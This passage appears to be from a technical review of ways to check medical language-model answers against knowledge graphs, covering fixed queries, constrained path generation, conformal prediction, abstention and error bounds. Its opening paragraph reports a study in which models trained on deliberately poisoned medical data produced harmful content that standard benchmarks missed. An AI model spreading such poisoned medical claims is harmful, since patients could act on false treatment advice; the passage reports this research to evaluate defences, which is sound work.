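Alber and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) tested graph checking on models trained on false medical information, which they had deliberately added to a widely used training dataset. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) reports that even a small amount could produce harmful models. Standard medical benchmarks did not reveal which models had learned from the corrupted text. NYU Langone, where the team works, reports that checking against relations in a biomedical graph detected 91.9% of the harmful content in near-real time. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) puts the check's precision at about 80%, so roughly one flag in five was a false alarm.

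This is a strong result for a check that doesn't depend on the model under test, but the check needs a clean graph. If a builder extracted the graph from the same corrupted text, the false claims could match false edges and pass.

The share of false alarms would also be higher in ordinary use, where errors are less common than in a test full of deliberate ones. CuraView's figures allow a rough estimate. Its default setting plants errors in 40% of suitable sentences. If 40% of the test sentences contained a contradiction, a recall of 90.9% and a precision of 76.5% imply that the system wrongly flagged about 19% of the correct sentences. Ye and colleagues cite an earlier study in which clinicians found hallucinations in 1.47% of nearly 13,000 sentences from AI-written clinical summaries. At a rate of 1.5%, precision would be

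(0.015 × 0.909) / (0.015 × 0.909 + 0.985 × 0.186) = 0.07

Only about 7% of the flags would mark real errors. The test summaries averaged 22 sentences, so a doctor would see about four false alarms per summary, and only about one summary in three would contain a real error.

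## Guarantees from fixed queries, constrained generation and statistical bounds

An error rate measured on one test set, such as CuraView's, can change with the next set of questions. A guarantee is stronger because it must hold whenever its assumptions do. Developers of graph systems can get one by showing database results directly, restricting what a model can write, or calibrating a threshold on past cases, but each of these guarantees covers less than a patient might expect.

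### Showing the query result itself

The strictest guarantee requires that no language model write the final answer. A developer writes a query in advance, such as the earlier Cypher request for a drug's contraindications. The program fills in the drug, runs the query and prints the result in a fixed sentence. If the database software works and the program picked the right node, the reader gets exactly the matching triples in the graph. The program that answered the invented-fact questions without a language model had this guarantee. The influenza system did not, because a model rewrote what its prewritten queries returned.

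The guarantee is only that the output matches the graph. If the graph contains the false triple (propranolol, recommended in, asthma), the program will print it. If the program returns an empty list, the graph records no contraindications for the drug, but the drug may still have some. The guarantee also doesn't establish that contraindications were what the patient needed to know about.

Fixed abstention rules can make the program decline to answer in some of these failure cases. It might decline when no node matches the drug's name, when the query returns nothing, or when the graph holds two opposite relations between the same nodes. These rules always apply when their conditions are met, but none of them detects when a phrase has been linked to the wrong node.

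*Constrained Entity Selection under Partial Knowledge for LLM-Based Knowledge Graph QA* (2026) describes graph queries as precise and verifiable but brittle, because correct queries are hard to generate for a complicated graph and the graph must be complete. Its own approach checks possible answers with a three-valued logic (true, false or unknown), so a missing fact doesn't rule out a correct answer. The approach still assumes that the facts in the graph are correct.

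### Restricting a model to paths in the graph

A fixed query can answer only questions that its author foresaw. Constrained generation is more flexible, because the model chooses its own path through the graph while a program blocks any path that the graph doesn't contain. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, do this with a prefix tree, which stores many phrases so that those with the same beginning share a branch:

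1. The program starts from the entities in the question and collects every path of up to two hops.
2. It writes each path in a fixed format and splits it into tokens.
3. It stores these sequences of tokens in the tree.
4. The model starts to write a path. At each step, the program finds the tokens that continue a branch of the tree and sets the probability of every other token to zero.
5. Once the path is complete, the restriction ends and the model freely writes a possible answer.
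6. The program keeps ten paths with their answers, and a second, general-purpose model uses them to write the final answer.

For propranolol, a very small tree would look like this:

```
propranolol
├── treats ── hypertension
└── contraindicated in ── asthma
```

With this tree, the model can't write that propranolol is safe in asthma. But suppose that after "propranolol" it would have given "safe in" a probability of 70%, "treats" 20% and "contraindicated in" 10%. Blocking "safe in" leaves "treats" twice as likely as "contraindicated in". The model will then probably write that propranolol treats hypertension, which is a real path in the graph but doesn't answer a question about asthma.

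Luo and colleagues tested the method on two sets of general-knowledge questions, WebQSP and CWQ. They report "zero reasoning hallucination", meaning that every path exists in the graph. The design ensures this, but not that the answer is correct. With GPT-4o-mini as the final model, 7.8% of WebQSP questions and 24.2% of CWQ questions got no correct answer.

Removing the restriction lowered accuracy on WebQSP but barely changed it on CWQ. However, only 48.1% of the correct answers on CWQ still came with a path that existed in the graph. In one example, the unrestricted model correctly answered that the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from Mobile, but its path gave his birthplace as Tampa. On CWQ, the restriction mainly made correct answers easier to check.

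The gains on medical questions were smaller. With a graph built from the UMLS, accuracy on MedQA rose from 64% to 66% for ChatGPT and from 75% to 79% for GPT-4o-mini. The model that wrote the paths had been trained only on a general-knowledge graph, which may have limited the gain. The baseline was each model alone, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the restriction from that of supplying graph facts.

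### Valid paths and wrong answers

A valid path may prove little, as one of the successful examples in the same paper shows. Asked who Niall Ferguson's wife is, the system followed an edge from Ferguson to his child Thomas and another from Thomas to his parent Ayaan Hirsi Ali. The answer is right, but the path establishes only that the two have a child together, so the same path could lead to a former partner.

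Medical graphs contain many paths of this kind. *VeriLLMed* (2026), a tool for finding errors in medical models, collects the shortest paths between a patient's symptoms and the diagnosis, then has a language model remove the ones that are valid in the graph but irrelevant to the case. That step depends on the model's judgement, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

The guarantee also does not cover the final answer. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) points out that the restriction applies to the path but not to the possible answers or to the step that combines them. Misreading at this stage is common in a related system that generates paths before answering. *Reward on Path* (2026) reports that the system failed to fully answer 490 WebQSP questions, although it had generated the right path for 57.6% of them. On CWQ, it had generated the right path in 51.5%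 of 1,616 failures.

Sometimes the right path isn't available. CWQ questions can need up to four hops, but Luo and colleagues' tree stops at two. *TRIAGE* (2026) warns that constrained generation fails silently when the graph is incomplete or contains extraction errors, because the output doesn't show whether the graph or the model is at fault. The model has to complete some path even when none fits, unless the developer gives it a way to decline. *TTFT-Aware Graph Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which describes a medical system that makes the model cite a path for each claim, explicitly assumes a vetted graph with recorded sources.

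### Calibrating a threshold on past cases

For any model, conformal prediction can give the probability, on average, that an answer is correct, which fixed queries and constrained generation cannot do. The developer needs calibration cases (past cases with known answers) and a score that is high when the system does badly. For a multiple-choice question, the score could be 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option.

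The developer then chooses α, the error rate to tolerate. With *n* calibration cases, the threshold is the *k*-th smallest score, where

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new question, the system returns every option whose score is at or below the threshold. The guarantee, known as coverage, is

P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, *k* is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If the new case and the 99 calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally probable, the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

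The proof holds even if the model is inaccurate, but a strict target requires enough calibration cases. For α = 0.01, the minimum is 99, and with exactly 99 the threshold is the highest score. The 90% is an average over the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. If the cases are independent, the true coverage from one set of 99 varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

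*Correctness Coverage Evaluation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Ke, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a method of this kind kept to the chosen error rates on MedQA and two other benchmarks. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) shows that such a result can hide problems. She tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Jais-adapted-7B, on medical exam questions with a 90% target. The last column is calculated from her figures.

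| Model and language | Accuracy | Coverage | Share of options in the average set | Sets with every option | Coverage when the set excludes an option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56.1% | 90.5% | 63% | 25% | 87% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43.0% | 90.1% | 78% | 40% | 84% |
| Jais, English | 36.9% | 90.2% | 86% | 55% | 78% |
| Jais, Arabic | 30.8% | 90.0% | 89% | 67% | 70% |

All four met the target, but a set that contains every option always includes the right answer without narrowing the choice. When Jais excluded at least one option from an Arabic question, the set contained the right answer only about 70% of the time. Stronger models would produce smaller sets, but the guarantee holds whether or not the sets are small.

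### Thresholds inside a graph search

*Towards Trustworthy Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies conformal thresholds to the search itself. Its system, UAG, uses one threshold to decide which edges to follow, a second to decide which nodes to keep as possible answers, and a third to compare those nodes with a language model's answer. Errors from the three steps can add up, so a controller tries different combinations of error rates and selects those that keep the total below α.

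UAG returns a set of answers. When asked which religions people practise in Indonesia, it returned all four correct answers and one wrong one, "The Language of the Gods", which is another name for Sanskrit. Ni and colleagues report that UAG met every target on WebQSP and CWQ.

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Path Reasoning*, dispute the guarantee. Each threshold depends on all the calibration cases and determines which nodes the next step can reach, so they argue that the later scores are no longer exchangeable. There may also be a simpler problem. Ni and colleagues calibrated on the training questions and trained their similarity program on the training data. If these were the same questions, their scores would probably look better than those of new questions.

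Lin and colleagues instead calibrate on whole questions, scoring each by its best-scoring path to a correct answer. At α = 0.3 on WebQSP, their method covered 76.8% of questions with an average of 17.8 answers per set, while UAG covered 72.3% with 98.8. On CWQ, UAG missed its target at every α of 0.5 or below.

This is a clear improvement, but even the strictest setting tested, 0.3, allows the set to miss every correct answer for three questions in ten. The search also limits coverage, whatever the threshold. If it finds a correct path for only 80% of questions, coverage cannot reach 90%.

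### Removing doubtful claims

Patients don't supply a list of options with their questions. For free-text answers, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, use the same mathematics to decide which claims to delete. A program splits an answer into claims and scores its confidence in each one. For every calibration answer, it finds the lowest cut-off at which all the remaining claims are correct. It then takes the *k*-th smallest of these cut-offs and applies it to new answers. Under exchangeability,

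P(every remaining claim is correct) ≥ 1 − α

On short biographies written by GPT-4, this raised the share of answers without a false claim from about 25% to about 80%, while keeping around half of the claims. The test used only 50 biographies, and Mohri and Hashimoto did the labelling themselves. "Correct" here means correct according to whoever labelled the calibration answers. If a developer labels them by comparing them with a graph, the guarantee covers agreement with the graph, even where the graph is wrong.

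Deleting claims can also make an answer more dangerous. If propranolol's asthma warning scores lower than the claim about its benefit, the filter might remove only the warning, and the guarantee would still hold.

### What abstention costs

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success under this guarantee. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) measured how often answers end up empty when a system searches text in several steps. At a 95% target, 95.8% to 97.2% of answers had no unsupported claims, but only 9.7% to 51.4% had any content left.

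The worst case was GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries:

| Target | Answers with any content | Of those, fully supported |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64.6% | 70.3% |
| 90% | 32.0% | 73.9% |
| 95% | 9.7% | 71.7% |

The stricter target made the system refuse far more often but barely improved the answers it did give. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, however, the fully supported share of the same model's non-empty answers rose from 80.7% to 95.1%, although just over half of all answers were empty at the strictest target. The benefit of filtering depends on how well the score separates supported claims from unsupported ones.

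These figures are rough, because each set had 60 questions and the model that wrote the answers also judged them. With 30 questions for calibration and a 95% target, the formula gives *k* = 30, so the most difficult question determined the threshold. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, also found many empty answers at strict targets. They recommend reporting the share of answers that still have content and whether that content is enough to answer the question.

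In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) filtered GPT-3.5's answer to a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine. Guaranteeing a 90% probability that no false claims remained meant removing nearly everything. Their alternative keeps at least 70% of the claims in most answers and lowers the guaranteed probability as needed, here to 63%. The reader gets almost the whole answer, with a warning that there may be a 37% chance of at least one false claim.

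A simpler abstention rule is to answer only when the model is confident. Mariya found that Qwen's error rate fell from 43.9% to 9.8% when it answered only the 20% of English questions on which it was most confident. Out of 1,000 questions, that means about 20 wrong answers instead of 439, but about 381 of the 800 withheld answers would have been correct. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the user does without an answer. A doctor can look it up elsewhere, but a patient asking about a drug might take it anyway.

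### Rare conditions and changed guidelines

A 90% guarantee applies to the average case. Suppose 95% of questions are about common conditions and have 92% coverage, while the other 5% are about rare diseases and have 52% coverage:

0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.52 = 0.90

The system meets its target even though it fails on nearly half the questions about rare diseases. Cherian and colleagues found a similar pattern in biographies, where filtered answers were less reliable for people who probably appeared less often in the training data.

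A developer can measure coverage separately by specialty, as *Mind the Gap* (2025) does for clinical questions, or set a separate threshold for each group. Each group then needs enough calibration cases of its own, which are hardest to collect for rare diseases. No method can guarantee useful coverage for every individual patient without further assumptions about the data.

A change in guidelines breaks the exchangeability assumption. Suppose experts labelled the calibration answers when guidelines still recommended beta-blockers as a first treatment for high blood pressure, so they marked this recommendation as correct. After the guidelines change, the same claim gets the same score from the old evidence and still passes the threshold, but it is now wrong. The program cannot detect this and still displays the 90% guarantee.

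Other mismatches between calibration and test data can push error rates well above the target. In *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026), a threshold calibrated on arithmetic problems with a 5% target gave an error rate of 14.8% on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Calibrating on GSM8K and testing on the arithmetic problems gave 5.1%, so a mismatch doesn't always raise the error rate much. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that coverage fell below target when only the mix of diagnoses changed.

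Replacing the model can also invalidate the calibration. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) proves that the usual guarantee need not hold if the model or its settings differ between calibration and use. A hospital that updates its graph, prompt or model would therefore have to calibrate again. After a guideline change, it would also have to relabel the affected cases.

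### Adding up the errors of a whole system

A developer who has an upper limit on the error rate of each step can also put a limit on the total. Suppose a needed fact is wrong in at most 5% of cases, the search misses it in at most 10%, and the model misreads it in at most 3%. Then

P(at least one failure) ≤ 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.18

This is called the union bound. Like the lower limit for a chain of edges, it doesn't assume that the failures are independent. Out of 100 cases, at most 5 have a wrong fact, 10 a missed one and 3 a misread one. If no case has two failures, at most 18 cases are affected, and any overlap makes the number smaller. Assuming independence would lower the bound from 18% to 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.97, or 17.1%.

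The three rates must describe the same kind of case, so an error rate for randomly chosen edges can't be used. If a question needs three facts and each is wrong in up to 5% of cases, the first term becomes 15%. The rates are also estimates. If each is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, the chances of error add in the same way, so all three limits hold together with at least 85% confidence.

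Even with perfect estimates, the 18% limit applies only to these three failures. The rate of wrong answers can differ because a model may answer correctly from memory after the search misses a fact, or read every fact correctly and combine them badly. The bound also treats all failures alike, so missing a minor detail counts as much as missing a contraindication. It doesn't account for whether the facts apply to the patient, so it doesn't cover cases such as a patient who never mentions having asthma.
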